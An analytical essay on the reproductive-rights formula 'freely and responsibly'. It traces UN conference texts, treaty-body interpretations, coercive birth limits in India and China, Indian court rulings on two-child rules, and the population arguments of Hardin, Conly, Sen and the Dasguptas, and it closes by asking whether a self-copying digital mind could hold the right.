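That opening paragraph has also changed since 1974. Under the Bucharest Plan, making population policy was "the sovereign right of each nation", to be exercised "without external interference". At Cairo, governments dropped the words about interference and required conformity with "universally recognized international human rights". The change is smaller than it looks, because governments had already agreed at Bucharest, in paragraph 14(d), that population policies should be consistent with recognised human rights of individual freedom.

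In Beijing a year later, governments took the formula from paragraph 7.3 of the Cairo Programme of Action. The Beijing passage, as given in the Global Health and Human Rights Database, has the same "number, spacing and timing", whereas Principle 8 leaves out timing. It also keeps "all couples and individuals", which delegates had spent a Saturday in Cairo arguing about.

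## May a state enforce the responsibility by limiting births?

Governments did not specify at any of the conferences from Tehran to Beijing whether a state may intervene when a couple decides irresponsibly. Officials, judges and campaigners have since read "responsibly" in three ways. Some take it as a moral appeal that people may ignore. Others take it as a duty to the community and conclude that a state may enforce it, if necessary by limiting births. Still others think it gives the state a duty to supply the information and contraceptives people need to decide responsibly.

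The family planning movement mostly treated the responsibility as a matter for moral appeal. Wahren complains that since Cairo people have come to see procreation as a right "divorced from responsibility", and he thinks this is why fertility has stopped falling in some poorer countries. Yet he proposes no legal limit. The programmes he admires, from the three decades before 1994, supplied contraceptives and ran media campaigns for small families. A participant in the 1974 Bucharest conference took a gentler line in an IPPF Europe publication, reporting that most delegates rejected the idea that family planning meant only having fewer births, and welcomed "responsible parenthood" as a wider and more human phrase, useful above all in education. A government that accepts this view can only repeat the appeal to people who hear it and still have eight children.

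Advocates of reproductive rights start from what a person needs to decide well. Governments did the same in one passage of the Cairo text, quoted by UNFPA, where they agreed that family planning programmes must aim "to enable couples and individuals to decide freely and responsibly", with informed choices and a full range of safe methods. A woman whose clinic has no contraceptives can hardly decide how many children to have. If the duty lies with the state, the government rather than the woman has failed when she has a seventh child.

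A government can accept that duty and still care a great deal about population size. In 1974 Henry Kissinger, the U.S. Secretary of State, commissioned a study of population growth from the National Security Council. Birke quotes the study's advice that American officials should keep asserting their concern for the couple's right to decide "freely and responsibly" and to have the information and means to do so, because this would help minimise charges of imperialism. The Council wanted fewer births, which voluntary contraception would produce.

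### The argument from Article 29

United Nations leaders and UNESCO drew a case for enforcement from Article 29 of the Universal Declaration. The case needs two steps. First, everyone has duties to the community under the article's first paragraph, so a couple who have more children than the community can support may be neglecting one. Second, a state may limit rights by law under the second paragraph, so it can hold the couple to that duty.

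The drafters listed no duties in the first paragraph, so the claim that they include limiting family size needs its own argument. That claim is not absurd, since other people help pay for children's schools and hospitals. But the second paragraph permits only limits that serve certain ends, so a state can't use it to enforce just any duty. Even a government facing famine would have to show that a cap on births works and that its aim is not to shrink a minority.

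The argument is harder to make under the binding treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. When governments turned the Universal Declaration into the Covenant, they left out Article 29's general permission to limit rights. The Covenant mentions duties to the community only in its preamble, and it attaches permitted limits to particular rights, such as expression and peaceful assembly. Article 23, on the family, lists no permitted limits. States may suspend the article in a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the emergency strictly requires, and a slow rise in population would be hard to describe as such an emergency.

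### The Amsterdam symposium

The United Nations tried to settle the matter with a symposium on population and human rights, held in Amsterdam from 21 to 29 January 1974. Birke concludes that the symposium failed to reach a compromise between individual choice and the claims of the community.

The official summary is more positive. According to the UN Population Commission's *Report on the Third Special Session* (1974), the director of the UN Population Division told the commission that the experts had reaffirmed the right of couples to decide freely and responsibly. The experts noted that "responsibility" could refer to the unborn child, existing children, the family, the woman, the community, the nation and even the international community, but said it did not "imply a negation of the right to procreate according to one's own wishes". They recommended recognising a right not to procreate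 and opposed "any sort of coercion coming from the State".

Both accounts could be right. The experts seem to have agreed on what a state may not do but left open what a couple ought to do. They listed seven parties to whom a couple might owe something but did not rank them, so the list would not help a couple whose fifth child would thrive but whose country is short of water. They also acknowledged national sovereignty in population policy, which a government could cite against them. The director was summarising for a commission preparing the Bucharest conference, so he had some reason to emphasise agreement.

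Some members of the commission objected that people interpreted responsibility mainly as having fewer children, which they thought contradicted a child's right to life and to what it needs to develop. They thought responsibility involved the whole of society and education in the broadest sense. This view shifts much of the burden from parents to everybody else, and so comes close to putting the duty on the state. An observer reserved his government's position on several points until he could read the symposium's report in the appropriate language, given its "juridical, ethical and philosophical nature".

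Birke describes a small group of international lawyers who specialised in population from the mid-1970s and debated whether the Tehran resolution was legally binding and whether it would allow a community to impose a maximum number of children by force.

### What the treaty committees decided

The committees that monitor the human rights treaties have been much firmer than the symposium. In General Comment 19, the UN Human Rights Committee rejected family planning policies that are "discriminatory or compulsory", and a law that forbids a third child is compulsory in any ordinary sense. The committee recognised the possibility to procreate only "in principle", which leaves room for exceptions, but it named none that would support a cap on births. It also noted that Article 17 of the Covenant prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with the family.

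The committee that monitors CEDAW, the treaty that makes the "freely and responsibly" formula binding, first addressed forced procedures. Its General Recommendation 19 of 1992, reprinted in part in the collection *Health*, treats compulsory sterilisation or abortion as an infringement of women's right to decide on the number and spacing of their children. The committee asked states to prevent coercion "in regard to fertility and reproduction".

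Two years later, the Committee on the Elimination of Discrimination against Women went further. Its *General recommendation No. 21* (1994) says that a decision to have children or not should preferably follow consultation with a spouse or partner, but "must not nevertheless be limited by spouse, parent, partner or Government". This rules out a legal maximum on births even if the state forces nobody to have surgery. It also ranks the woman's decision above her husband's, which no conference text had done.

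The committee gave an unusual reason for this. In its comments on Article 16(1)(e), it wrote that women's responsibilities to bear and raise children affect their education, work, personal development and health, and concluded that "for these reasons" women are entitled to decide. It did not explain "responsibly", although the word is in the article. The committee treated the burden of children as a reason to give women this freedom, because they carry most of it, whereas a supporter of birth limits would treat the burden as a reason to limit the freedom.

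The reasoning is less persuasive for costs that fall on other people, which are usually why governments limit births. The committee touched on this problem in its next paragraph, noting general agreement that voluntary regulation of births improves families' health and helps to preserve the environment. It evidently expected free choice to give the community most of what it wanted. If free choice failed to do so somewhere, the ban on government limits would still apply, but the committee offered nothing to offset the costs.

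General Recommendation 21 also connects free choice with a duty on the state, because women need information about contraceptives and guaranteed access to sex education and family planning services to make an informed decision. Later committees have taken the same approach. UNFPA notes that the Committee on the Rights of the Child wants states to give adolescents access to information on family planning. The Center for Reproductive Rights' *Breaking Ground* (2024), a digest of treaty-body positions by an advocacy group, lists among people's freedoms a right to "free and responsible decisions and choices" about their bodies, free from violence, coercion and discrimination. The word "responsible" is therefore still used, but together with a ban on coercion, and it describes the decision without giving anyone power over it.

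### Governments that limited births

Between 1975 and 1977 Indira Gandhi's government ruled India under a state of emergency. Birke reports 8.1 million forced sterilisations in those years, and says officials threatened some people, such as government employees, with losing their jobs if they refused. In 1976 Gandhi defended the campaign at a medical conference. She said the government should not hesitate to take "drastic" steps, and that some personal rights had to be "kept in abeyance, for the human rights of the nation", namely the right to live and the right to progress.

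Gandhi accepted that the state was setting personal rights aside, and claimed that the nation's rights came first. She did not argue that sterilising people was compatible with their right to decide, or that those who refused had decided badly, so her defence was not really an interpretation of "responsibly". Article 29 would have given her little help, because it permits limits by the standards of a democratic society, and her government had suspended much of democratic life. The sterilisations were part of the reason voters removed her in 1977.

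By 1983 Indira Gandhi was prime minister again, and she shared that year's United Nations Population Award with Qian Xinzhong, the minister in charge of family planning in China. At the United Nations for the award, she put the point differently, suggesting that the community's responsibility to the individual brings down the death rate and "the individual's responsibility to the community" brings down the birth rate. The remark could be a moral appeal or a case for enforcement, and after the Emergency few listeners would have been sure which she meant.

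Vida Tomšič, who directed Yugoslavia's state Family Planning Council, argued in 1973 that only a socialist society could overcome the conflict between the individual's right to "free and responsible parenthood" and social population policy. As Birke summarises her view, the will of the people in such a society is the same as the will of the state, so its population policy cannot violate their rights. Yugoslavia had co-sponsored the Tehran resolution, and in 1974 it wrote the resolution's formula into its constitution.

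This assumes what it needs to show, that the couple's will and the state's coincide. If they do, couples will already be having the number of children the state hopes for, and it has no need to enforce anything. If a couple want a fourth child and the state objects, the wills do not coincide, and Tomšič's theory can be defended only by claiming that the couple don't know what they want, which would be a useful claim for a government with a birth limit.

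China went furthest in practice and put the duty into law. Its 1982 constitution directs the state to promote family planning so that population growth fits the plans for economic and social development, and it gives husband and wife a duty to practise family planning. A single article of the 2001 population law gave citizens both a right to have children and a duty to practise family planning according to law. On this approach the right and the duty are consistent, because the state decides how much of the right a responsible citizen may use. Families who exceeded the limit had to pay what officials called a "social compensation fee", a name that presented the payment as compensation to the public for the cost of an extra child rather than as a punishment.

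Limiting births leaves very little of "freely". A couple who may have one child, or must pay heavily for a second, can still choose when to have the first. At Cairo, China proposed a ban on coercion, which was consistent with its own policy only if its measures did not count as coercion. That is easier to claim about a fee than about a forced abortion. China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it, so it is not bound by the treaty that General Comment 19 interprets. It is a party to CEDAW, though, and General Recommendation 21 applies directly to its limits.

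### The "little price" in India

India's courts have considered a rule milder than a cap on births. In 1994 the state of Haryana barred anyone with more than two living children from serving as a village head or as a member of a village, block or district council. Lawmakers delayed the rule by a year so that nobody would lose office over a pregnancy already under way. After that, a sitting member who had a third child had to leave office.

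In *Javed & Ors. Vs. State of Haryana & Ors* (2003), three judges of the Supreme Court of India considered more than a hundred petitions and appeals. They sorted the objections into five: that the rule was arbitrary, did not serve its purpose, was discriminatory, violated the freedom to have "as many children as one chooses", and violated freedom of religion. They rejected all five.

The judges applied a standard test of equality, under which a law may treat two groups differently if a clear feature separates them and the difference has a rational connection to the law's aim. People with three children are easy to tell from people with two, and Haryana's aim was to popularise family planning through a "disincentive". The petitioners had objected that a third child does not make anyone a worse councillor. The judges rejected this objection because village councils carry out family welfare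 programmes and elected leaders influence people by example. They quoted India's National Population Policy of 2000 on the value of leaders' support for small families. They said the limit of two "could have been more or less", and that choosing it was a matter of policy that courts should not examine.

On liberty, the judges first held that standing for election in India is a right granted by statute, not a fundamental right, so a statute can attach conditions to it. They then denied that the law stopped anyone from having children. *Two-child norm for panchayat elections*, in The Indian Express, quotes them as saying that anyone who wants more than two children is "free to do so under the law as it stands now", but should "pay a little price". The words "as it stands now" are a little ominous, since they leave open how the judges would have viewed a law that forbade a third child.

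The judges also relied on citizens' duties. Mainstream Weekly quotes them as saying that fundamental rights "are not to be read in isolation", and that courts must read them together with the constitution's directive principles and fundamental duties. UN officials argued in the same way from Article 29. India's health minister told the Lok Sabha (2005), the lower house of parliament, that the court had described population growth as alarming and a menace to be checked.

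AIDWA, an Indian women's organisation, objected in *On SC Verdict on Two-Child Norm* (2003) that the judgment contradicted both the Cairo declaration and India's own population policy, which rejects coercive methods, and that it would create an underclass without the right to stand for election. The magazine Frontline also saw the judgment as negating the goals of Cairo.

Whether the judges were right depends on what counts as coercion. In their favour, nobody in Haryana lost the ability to have a third child, and most people never stand for the village council. But disqualification is a real loss for someone who wants to hold office, and it falls on some people who had little choice about having another child. A wife whose husband insists on a son may lose her seat for a decision that was mostly his. The judges' premise about elections is also weaker under international law. Article 25 of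 the Covenant, which India has joined, gives every citizen a right to be elected without "unreasonable restrictions", so a government cannot treat candidacy as a favour to grant on its own terms and would have to defend the two-child condition as reasonable.

The penalties have also grown heavier. Rajasthan bars anyone with more than two children on or after 1 June 2002 from certain state jobs. An unsuccessful candidate challenged the rule, the state's High Court treated the matter as one of policy, and in February 2024 the Supreme Court of India (2024) upheld the rule, relying on Javed. JURIST's *India Supreme Court upholds state public employment policy* (2024) reports that the judges repeated that the classification was not discriminatory because it was meant to promote family planning. Losing a livelihood is much worse than losing a seat on a village council, but the reasoning did not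 change. In Uttar Pradesh, a bill that the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *Demography, Democracy and Population Policies* criticises would have extended the penalties to welfare benefits. At some point, a heavier disincentive becomes compulsion for anyone who is poor, and Javed contains no test for identifying that point.

### After the fear of overpopulation

On 4 November 2026 two judges of India's Supreme Court asked for the court's decision in *Javed* to be reconsidered. The case concerned Mangala Bhimrao Ingle, who was elected head of the village of Kakoda, in Maharashtra, in 2022. An official disqualified her in October 2024 because she had had a third child in 2014, and the Bombay High Court upheld the decision. Maharashtra's rule, which dates from 1995, counts twins born after a first child as one child. This suggests that the rule is aimed less at the number of children than at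 the parents' decision to try for another.

Justices Narasimha and Aradhe wrote that laws penalising a third child "have lost their relevance". According to Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court calls for fresh look at 2-child norms*, they noted that India's fertility had fallen from 3.02 children per woman in 2003 to 1.9 in 2024, below the replacement level of about 2.1. They let Ingle stay in office until the court decides her appeal. But they did not rule on whether the Maharashtra law is valid, because she had not directly challenged it and a two-judge bench cannot overrule the three-judge decision in Javed. They referred the question to a larger bench, and Javed remains the law in India until that bench rules.

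Most of the judges' reasoning is about population numbers. A law may have been valid when it was made, they wrote, and have become invalid because "the foundation on which it rested has changed". This is a much weaker protection than General Recommendation 21, because if limits are wrong when fertility is low, they might be right again when it is high. No judge in the case had digital minds in view, but a population of minds that could double in an afternoon would bring back the rapid growth whose end the judges relied on.

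Outlook India's *Supreme Court Refers Two-Child Disqualification Law for Local Body Elections* reports that they were also concerned about reproductive autonomy as part of the constitutional right to personal liberty, and about women, who may bear more of the penalty where patriarchal families influence the decision to have children. If the larger bench adopts that reasoning, its ruling would not depend on the birth rate.

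A lawyer assisting the court counted at least six Indian states with the restriction still in force: Assam, Goa, Gujarat, Maharashtra, Odisha and Uttarakhand. Seven have repealed it and fifteen have none. The Indian Express also names six, but its list shares only Maharashtra and Odisha with the lawyer's and includes Haryana and Rajasthan, perhaps because it describes the laws as states first passed them. The laws are also changing quickly. The Hans India's *HC upholds two-child norm for local body polls* reports that the High Court in Telangana relied on Javed to uphold that state's rule in October 2025, but a year later Telangana was not on the lawyer's list.

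Most national limits on births have been lifted. China ended its one-child policy in 2015 and has allowed three children since 2021, when it also abolished the social compensation fee. The three-child limit therefore remains in law without its main penalty. Vietnam had asked couples to have only one or two children, but since June 2025 it has let them decide the number themselves. Both governments were worried about their ageing populations, and neither appears to have been persuaded by General Recommendation 21.

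Governments worried about population decline now want more births, and the "freely and responsibly" formula protects people against them too. Sellers (2022), in *Keeping Human Rights in Family Planning Policy as Depopulation Fears Mount*, counted more than 90 countries and territories with fertility below 2.1 in 2021. Most of the measures he describes are inducements, such as parental leave, childcare subsidies, cash bonuses and cheaper housing, but some are restrictions. Iran passed a law in 2021 that bans public health providers from offering free contraceptives or voluntary sterilisation, some local governments in China have limited vasectomies, and Poland has required a prescription for emergency contraception since 2017.

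Sellers does not report any of these governments telling couples that they have a *responsibility* to have more children, though the Bucharest text leaves room for that argument. The restrictive governments have instead withdrawn the means of exercising the right, which CEDAW requires states to provide. Saxena (2026) reports, in *‘Country Has Changed…’, SC Terms Two‑Child Rule In Panchayat Polls ‘Useless’*, that Supreme Court judges observed at a July 2026 hearing that some Indian states still disqualify people for having a third child while others reward population growth. A couple's responsibilities are unlikely to depend on which state they live in.

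Not every government accepts that this right exists. C-Fam, which campaigns against the idea, points out that the United States has funded more family planning abroad than any other donor but has never officially recognised it as an internationally agreed human right. It also lists governments that entered reservations when the United Nations adopted development targets on reproductive health, including the African Group, the Gulf states, Iran, Ecuador and the Holy See. C-Fam attributes the dispute partly to abortion and partly to suspicion of the motives behind birth control programmes. Neither is an argument for letting states cap births, and governments that suspect population control have, if anything, more reason than others to oppose such a power.

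### How firmly the law answers

The state's duty has the strongest legal basis because it is written in a treaty, so no committee had to infer it. Article 16(1)(e) of CEDAW requires the governments it binds to ensure access to the information, education and means that people need to decide how many children to have. Some governments have avoided this duty through reservations. General Recommendation 21 noted "with alarm" how many states had entered reservations to all or part of Article 16.

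The law rejects enforcement by force almost as firmly. On the CEDAW committee's interpretation, compulsory sterilisation and abortion violate the right to decide, and they would be unlawful under other rules, such as the ban on inhuman treatment, even if the formula did not exist. The Human Rights Committee's word "compulsory" and the CEDAW committee's "must not" also exclude a legal maximum without forced surgery. But that exclusion depends on comments that are not themselves binding, and a determined government could rely on the strict reading of "the same rights". After thirty years of contrary interpretation the argument would be weak, but a state could make it in good faith.

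The law is least settled on penalties short of a ban. Cairo's "any form of coercion" could include the loss of a job or an elected seat, and "discriminatory" might cover a rule that falls mostly on women or the poor. But no committee text discussed here specifies how severe a penalty must be to count as coercion, and India's Supreme Court has upheld two such penalties. A government may still ask people to think of their children and their community, as the responsibility clause does, provided that it has given them the means to act on their decision and accepts whatever they decide.

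## Can an appeal to responsibility restrain population growth?

If a government may ask people to have fewer children but may not force them to, a lot depends on whether asking works. The American biologist Garrett Hardin was sure that it doesn't. Seven months after the Tehran conference, his paper *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) quoted a United Nations statement that any decision about family size "must irrevocably rest with the family itself". He thought this was false, and that anyone who cared about the truth had to reject the Universal Declaration of Human Rights too. The statement does not include the word "responsibly", but Hardin also attacked the talk of "responsible parenthood" that was common at the time.

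### Two arguments against relying on conscience

Hardin began with a pasture open to every herdsman in a district. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the money from selling it, while everyone who uses the pasture shares the damage from overgrazing. If one more animal earns its owner 1 unit and does 3 units of damage, spread evenly over 100 herdsmen, the owner gains 0.97 units and the group as a whole loses 2. Every herdsman has the same incentive, so they all keep adding animals until they ruin the pasture, even if none of them is stupid or wicked.

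He then applied the pasture argument to children. If each family lived only on its own resources, and the children of improvident parents starved, the public would have no reason to limit how many children people had. But in a welfare state other people help to feed and teach those children, so parents get the benefit of a large family and pay only part of its cost.

Let *b* be the value of another child to its parents, *c* the burden on them and *e* the burden on everyone else. Parents who think only of themselves have the child when *b* is greater than *c*. Existing people taken together lose when *b* is less than *c* + *e*. Hardin's tragedy consists of the births that meet both conditions. This calculation leaves out the child, who may be very glad to exist. It also doesn't imply that families grow without limit, since even selfish parents stop when *c* exceeds *b* for the next child.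 Hardin's forecast of ruin therefore depended on *c* staying low.

Conscience may lead parents to have fewer children for other people's sake, but Hardin argued that selection would erode this restraint. People differ in how readily they respond to an appeal to have fewer children, and those who ignore it have more children than those who heed it. If children take after their parents in this respect, each generation will be less responsive than the last. Hardin said it made no difference whether the attitude passed through genes or through upbringing.

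Suppose half of all couples heed the appeal and have two children, while the other half ignore it and have four. If all the children grow up to make the same choice as their parents, and marry people who do too, the couples who ignore the appeal rise from half of all couples to two thirds, then four fifths, then eight ninths. That takes three generations, or roughly one long human lifetime. Hardin quoted a much slower estimate by the physicist Charles Galton Darwin, who thought that evolving a stronger instinct to have children might take hundreds of generations.

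Hardin also thought appeals to conscience were unfair. He called asking for responsibility without sanctions "an attempt to get something for nothing", because it presses considerate people to give up what everyone else keeps. He preferred "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and parking fines. He did not propose a particular law on births.

### The people whom the right leaves out

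Other writers have accepted much of the pasture argument without accepting Hardin's remedy. The demographer Aisha Dasgupta and the economist Partha Dasgupta call the burden that a birth places on others an externality, meaning an effect on other people that the person acting does not have to take into account. In *Socially Embedded Preferences, Environmental Externalities, and Reproductive Rights* (2017), they conclude that basing family planning programmes entirely on individuals' reproductive rights is a mistake. They estimate that the world already has far more people than the biosphere could support at the living standard of upper middle-income countries, but they make no policy recommendations.

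In a talk in *Population and the Environment*, Aisha Dasgupta (2018) argued that letting the right to decide freely on the number of one's children "trump all competing interests" minimises the rights of those who suffer the environmental effects, especially future people. Her version of the right omits "responsibly". As written, the responsibility clause already answers part of her objection, because it asks parents to consider the community.

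United Nations agencies measure only the "freely" half of the formula. Their indicator of success in family planning is the share of women using modern contraception among all women who either use it or want to stop or delay having children. Partha Dasgupta (2018), in *Global Population Size and the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals*, pointed out that a country can improve its score if more women want to be pregnant.

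His example was Niger, where 12 per cent of married women used modern methods and just under 17 per cent had an unmet need for them, giving a score of about 41 per cent. If unmet need fell to 5 per cent because more women decided they wanted another baby, the score would rise to about 71 per cent even if no more women used contraception. Women in Niger had 7.6 children on average and said they wanted 9.5, so a programme that served their wishes might help them to have more. The United Nations expected the population to grow from 17.6 million in 2012 to over 72 million in 2050, and the average income was only a little above the international poverty line.

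Partha Dasgupta says that his argument expands the sphere in which people recognise rights, rather than opposing rights. Both a couple's right to a fifth child and a future person's claim to a habitable world would count, but he doesn't provide a way to rank them, and neither did the experts at Amsterdam in 1974. He concedes that people could reduce this conflict by each doing less environmental damage. As a modest remedy, he wants family planning programmes to get communities talking about family size, so that people's wishes change together.

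### Is there a right to a second child?

According to *Sarah Conly ’75*, a profile in Princeton Alumni Weekly, the philosopher Sarah Conly's 2016 book opens by denying that "we" have a right to more than one biological child. *One child* (Conly 2016), a short version of the book's argument, considers two ways of justifying a right to have children and finds that neither supports a right to a second child.

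One justification for a right to have children is that people have a right to whatever they need for a decent life. Conly doubts that anyone needs children for a decent life, but grants the claim for the sake of argument. She argues that one child meets the need, since it gives the parent the experience of raising a child. She compares this to the right to food, which covers basic nourishment but not lobster and champagne.

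The other justification is autonomy, the general claim to shape one's life by one's own values. Conly replies that rights based on autonomy depend on how much harm exercising them does. Free speech doesn't include falsely shouting "Fire!" in a crowded theatre, and religious freedom doesn't include human sacrifice. When she wrote, the United Nations forecast a population of 11.2 billion in 2100. She thinks a world with that many people would be so short of water, soil and perhaps food that having a second child is now too harmful to be a right.

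Conly limits the methods a state may use. If the only way to keep a trespasser out of a distant field is to shoot him, the owner must let him walk there, even though he has no right to. In the same way, governments may not force women to have abortions or be sterilised, because that would violate the right they do have over their bodies. She would allow education, free access to contraception, tax benefits for one-child families and fines for larger ones. She accepts that some people would pay the fine and have a second child anyway, much as some people steal despite the law.

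Her harm argument needs more support than her examples provide. A false alarm in a theatre is dangerous on its own, but one couple's second child makes almost no difference to the climate. The harm comes from billions of such decisions added together. Governments do regulate small contributions to a large harm, as when they tax fuel, so this doesn't defeat her argument, but it does mean that a limit should fit the total harm, and population is only one cause of that. *Social dimensions of fertility behavior and consumption patterns in the Anthropocene* (Barrett, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2020) attributes close to half of humanity's demand on the biosphere to the 16 per cent of the world's people who live in high-income countries, assuming that demand is proportional to economic output. Sub-Saharan Africa, where most of the expected population growth will happen, has around 14 per cent of the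 world's people and a little over 3 per cent of its economy. A rich couple with one child may well do more damage than a poor couple with five.

Conly agrees that people in rich countries contribute the most to greenhouse emissions, which is why she wants fines there. But fertility in those countries is already low, and a fine is least likely to deter the rich families whose children consume most.

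*Beyond the one-child policy*, a published response, traces her proposal to her earlier defence of coercive paternalism, the view that the state may override people's choices for their own good. That may explain how she came to the proposal, but her argument doesn't depend on paternalism, since it concerns harm to other people.

### Two claims that need separate arguments

Hardin moved quickly from a prediction about behaviour, that voluntary restraint will fail, to a moral claim, that society must limit births. Someone could accept the prediction and still think that fining people for having children is wrong, or would do more harm than the growth it prevents. Defending the moral claim takes strong commitments. The philosopher Carol Kates, for example, denies that reproductive liberty is a fundamental right and wants a global agreement to regulate it strictly until population reaches a sustainable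 level, though no such agreement exists.

In *Overpopulation and the Right to Childbearing*, Conly (2015) argues that if population growth is sufficiently likely to cause great suffering by harming the environment, people have no right to more than one child. According to *Sarah Conly, One Child*, a review of the book, she believes this condition holds now, but says that if it doesn't, the rest of her argument will apply when it does. Population forecasts have since fallen. She cited a projection of 11.2 billion people in 2100, while the United Nations projection that Barrett and colleagues used was 10.9 billion. The 2024 revision put the peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, followed by a slow decline. The lower forecasts weaken her premise but don't refute it, because ten billion people may still be too many.

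The economist Amartya Sen usually takes the other side of this dispute, but his *Fertility and Coercion* (1996) similarly argues that violating reproductive rights is justifiable only when the consequences of not doing so would be dire. Sen denies that they would be, because the disasters forecast by Thomas Malthus and the biologist Paul Ehrlich had not happened. So he and Conly disagree mainly about how bad the consequences would be and which policies work.

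### Fertility fell anyway

Hardin wrote when fear of overpopulation was at its height. Earlier in 1968, Ehrlich and his wife Anne had finished a first draft of *The Population Bomb*, which, according to Birke, recommended handing out contraceptives widely to avert hundreds of millions of deaths in the 1970s. By 2019, women worldwide were having 2.5 children on average, according to Barrett and colleagues, though the figure was still around 4.7 in sub-Saharan Africa. Most countries where fertility fell had never limited births by law.

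In *Population policy*, Sen (1997) compared India with China and Indian regions with one another. He found that fertility falls more securely, and often much faster, where young women gain the power to decide, through literacy or paid work, than where the state uses coercion. He pointed to the Indian state of Kerala, which had high female literacy and no limit on births. Its fertility fell from 3.0 births per woman in 1979 to 1.8 in 1991, while China's, under the one-child policy, fell from 2.8 to 2.0. This was not a controlled experiment, and China had already cut its fertility steeply in the 1970s by putting heavy pressure on couples. Still, the comparison makes it hard to argue that only compulsion works.

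Compulsion also did grave harm, most obviously through forced sterilisation in India and forced abortion in China. Programmes that counted as voluntary were not always so. Birke reports that some distributed intrauterine devices before anyone had shown them to be safe, that clinics in Kenya did not mention side effects, to get more people to accept the programmes, and that clinic workers in the Philippines withheld methods they thought less effective. Part of the fall in fertility that Wahren credits to programmes before 1994 therefore came from women who did not know what they were agreeing to.

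None of this shows that appeals to responsibility worked. UNFPA promotes reproductive choice, and its page *Choice can change the world* attributes smaller families to people having as few or as many children as they want. If that is right, most parents wanted two children for their own reasons and weren't making a sacrifice for the community. Hardin may have been right that conscience restrains people very little, but wrong that population would grow without that restraint.

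Barrett and colleagues, who include Paul Ehrlich, offer an explanation of why so many people came to want fewer children. In the pasture argument, a herdsman gains by adding an animal *whatever* the others do, but Barrett and colleagues think that a household's wish for children often depends on how many the neighbours have. The same couple would want six children if everyone else had six, and two if everyone else had two. Economists call this a coordination game. It can have two stable outcomes, so a village can stay at the larger family size even if every household would prefer that they all had the smaller one.

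In a coordination game, nobody has to give anything up for the common good. Say a village could settle at an average of either six children per couple or two, with a tipping point at four. If television, a clinic or a few women who break with custom bring the expected average below four, couples will want smaller families, and the average will fall to two. This is why Barrett and colleagues think the change requires neither coercion nor taxes.

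They cite three studies. In rural Kenya, women in close-knit communities were likely to use contraception if their social networks did and unlikely to if they did not. In Bangladesh, women in the same villages followed the practice of their own religious group and were unaffected by the other group's, even after researchers allowed for age, education and wealth. In India, states' fertility rates fell as cable television reached them at different times. The first two studies show that neighbours resemble each other, but something other than their influence on one another might explain this. The Indian evidence is stronger because of its timing, but television may have changed what people knew or wanted without changing what they expected their neighbours to do.

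UNFPA's office in India tells the story of Saraswati Devi, from Bihar, who married at 16 in 1976 and had five sons by 30. She never considered having more or fewer. The other women in her village had about that many, and people thought a woman with fewer was ill.

### What a responsible decision needs

It would be odd to call Saraswati Devi's five sons an irresponsible decision, because she hardly made a decision at all. Feminist writers on population policy start from cases like hers. In an essay published for the 1994 Cairo conference, Sonia Corrêa and Rosalind Petchesky defined reproductive rights in terms of the power to make informed decisions about childbearing and sex, and the resources to carry them out safely. They therefore counted conditions such as transport to a clinic, childcare and an income as necessary for having the right. Ruth Dixon-Mueller had argued the year before that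 women can exercise reproductive rights only if they also have rights in education, work and marriage. In *From Choice to Capabilities*, Atay and Périvier (2025) similarly discuss abortion in terms of what people are able to do, rather than in the language of choice.

On this account, "responsibly" places obligations on society before it places any on the woman, and these go beyond the state's legal duty to supply information and contraceptives. An appeal to a wife's conscience is misdirected if she can't refuse her husband. Hardin started from much the same idea, borrowing from the philosopher Charles Frankel the view that responsibility is "the product of definite social arrangements". But he took those arrangements to be sanctions, whereas the feminist writers had clinics, schools and equal marriages in mind.

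The Dasguptas' work supports them on one point. Partha Dasgupta describes a poor woman who is short of iron and more or less obliged to have sex. She needs contraception for her own health, but a survey that asks how many children she wants may miss that need. However, he uses the example to argue that officials shouldn't rely on what women say they want. This makes many feminists uneasy, because the clinic workers in the Philippines also thought they knew better than their patients. Changing a woman's circumstances and then accepting her answer avoids the risk of officials overriding her.

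The feminist account is less useful in the case of a woman who has money, schooling and an equal marriage, and wants six children. Her decision is as free as anyone's, but it still burdens other people. Corrêa, Petchesky and Dixon-Mueller can reply that few women in that position want six. This is a good reply in practice, but like Hardin's argument, it depends on how people happen to behave.

### Why Hardin's prediction failed for human beings

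Human reproduction is slow. Even at Niger's projected growth rate, among the fastest in the world, a population doubles about every nineteen years. That leaves time to open schools and clinics, and for girls to grow up with different expectations from their mothers'. A population that doubled every week would exhaust shared resources before people could agree on what to do.

Each child is also expensive for its parents, which in Hardin's terms means a high *c*. Conly notes that births fall in recessions and rise in recoveries, and that a small child may cost a couple one of their two incomes. She uses this as evidence that fines would work, but it also explains why so many countries didn't need them. The welfare states of Western Europe all have fertility below replacement, although Hardin expected the welfare state to remove the cost that limits family size. Free schooling and child benefits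 cover only part of that cost, and parents still give up time and wages.

The selection argument failed because children don't reliably copy their parents' family size. In the earlier example, couples with four children came to dominate because every child had as many children as its parents. If half of the children from four-child families choose to have two instead, the number of four-child families stays constant while the number of two-child families grows, so the share of couples with four children falls from a half to a third and then a quarter. Something like this has happened in most of the world, as people took their ideas of a normal family from neighbours, school and television as well as from home.

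Selection does favor those who want more offspring when that attitude passes on nearly intact, as it would from a mind to its exact copy. The Amish, a Christian community in North America, have large families and keep most of their children in the church. Their numbers have doubled about every twenty years, while the average family around them has shrunk.

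## Could a digital mind hold the right, and would a copy be its child?

The right to decide "freely and responsibly" how many children to have covers a digital mind that makes exact copies of itself only if the mind can hold the right and its copies are its children. Nobody needs to ask whether human parents meet these conditions, and the United Nations texts don't address them.

### What the words would cover

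CEDAW, the treaty that makes the formula binding, gives men and women "the same rights". A digital mind may have no sex, and a clause meant to make wives equal to husbands would do little for it. The conference texts look more promising because they extend the right to "individuals". In everyday English an individual is a single being considered apart from a group, and a digital mind could be one.

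Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the ordinary meaning of a term depends on its context and on the treaty's purpose, and it would be odd to read a conference programme more loosely. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights begins its first article with "all human beings". At the 1994 Cairo population conference, the delegates who argued over the word "individuals" were arguing about unmarried people, and there is no sign that any of them were considering software. As the texts stand, human rights law covers human beings, and a court that counted a digital mind among the "individuals" in the Cairo programme would be making new law.

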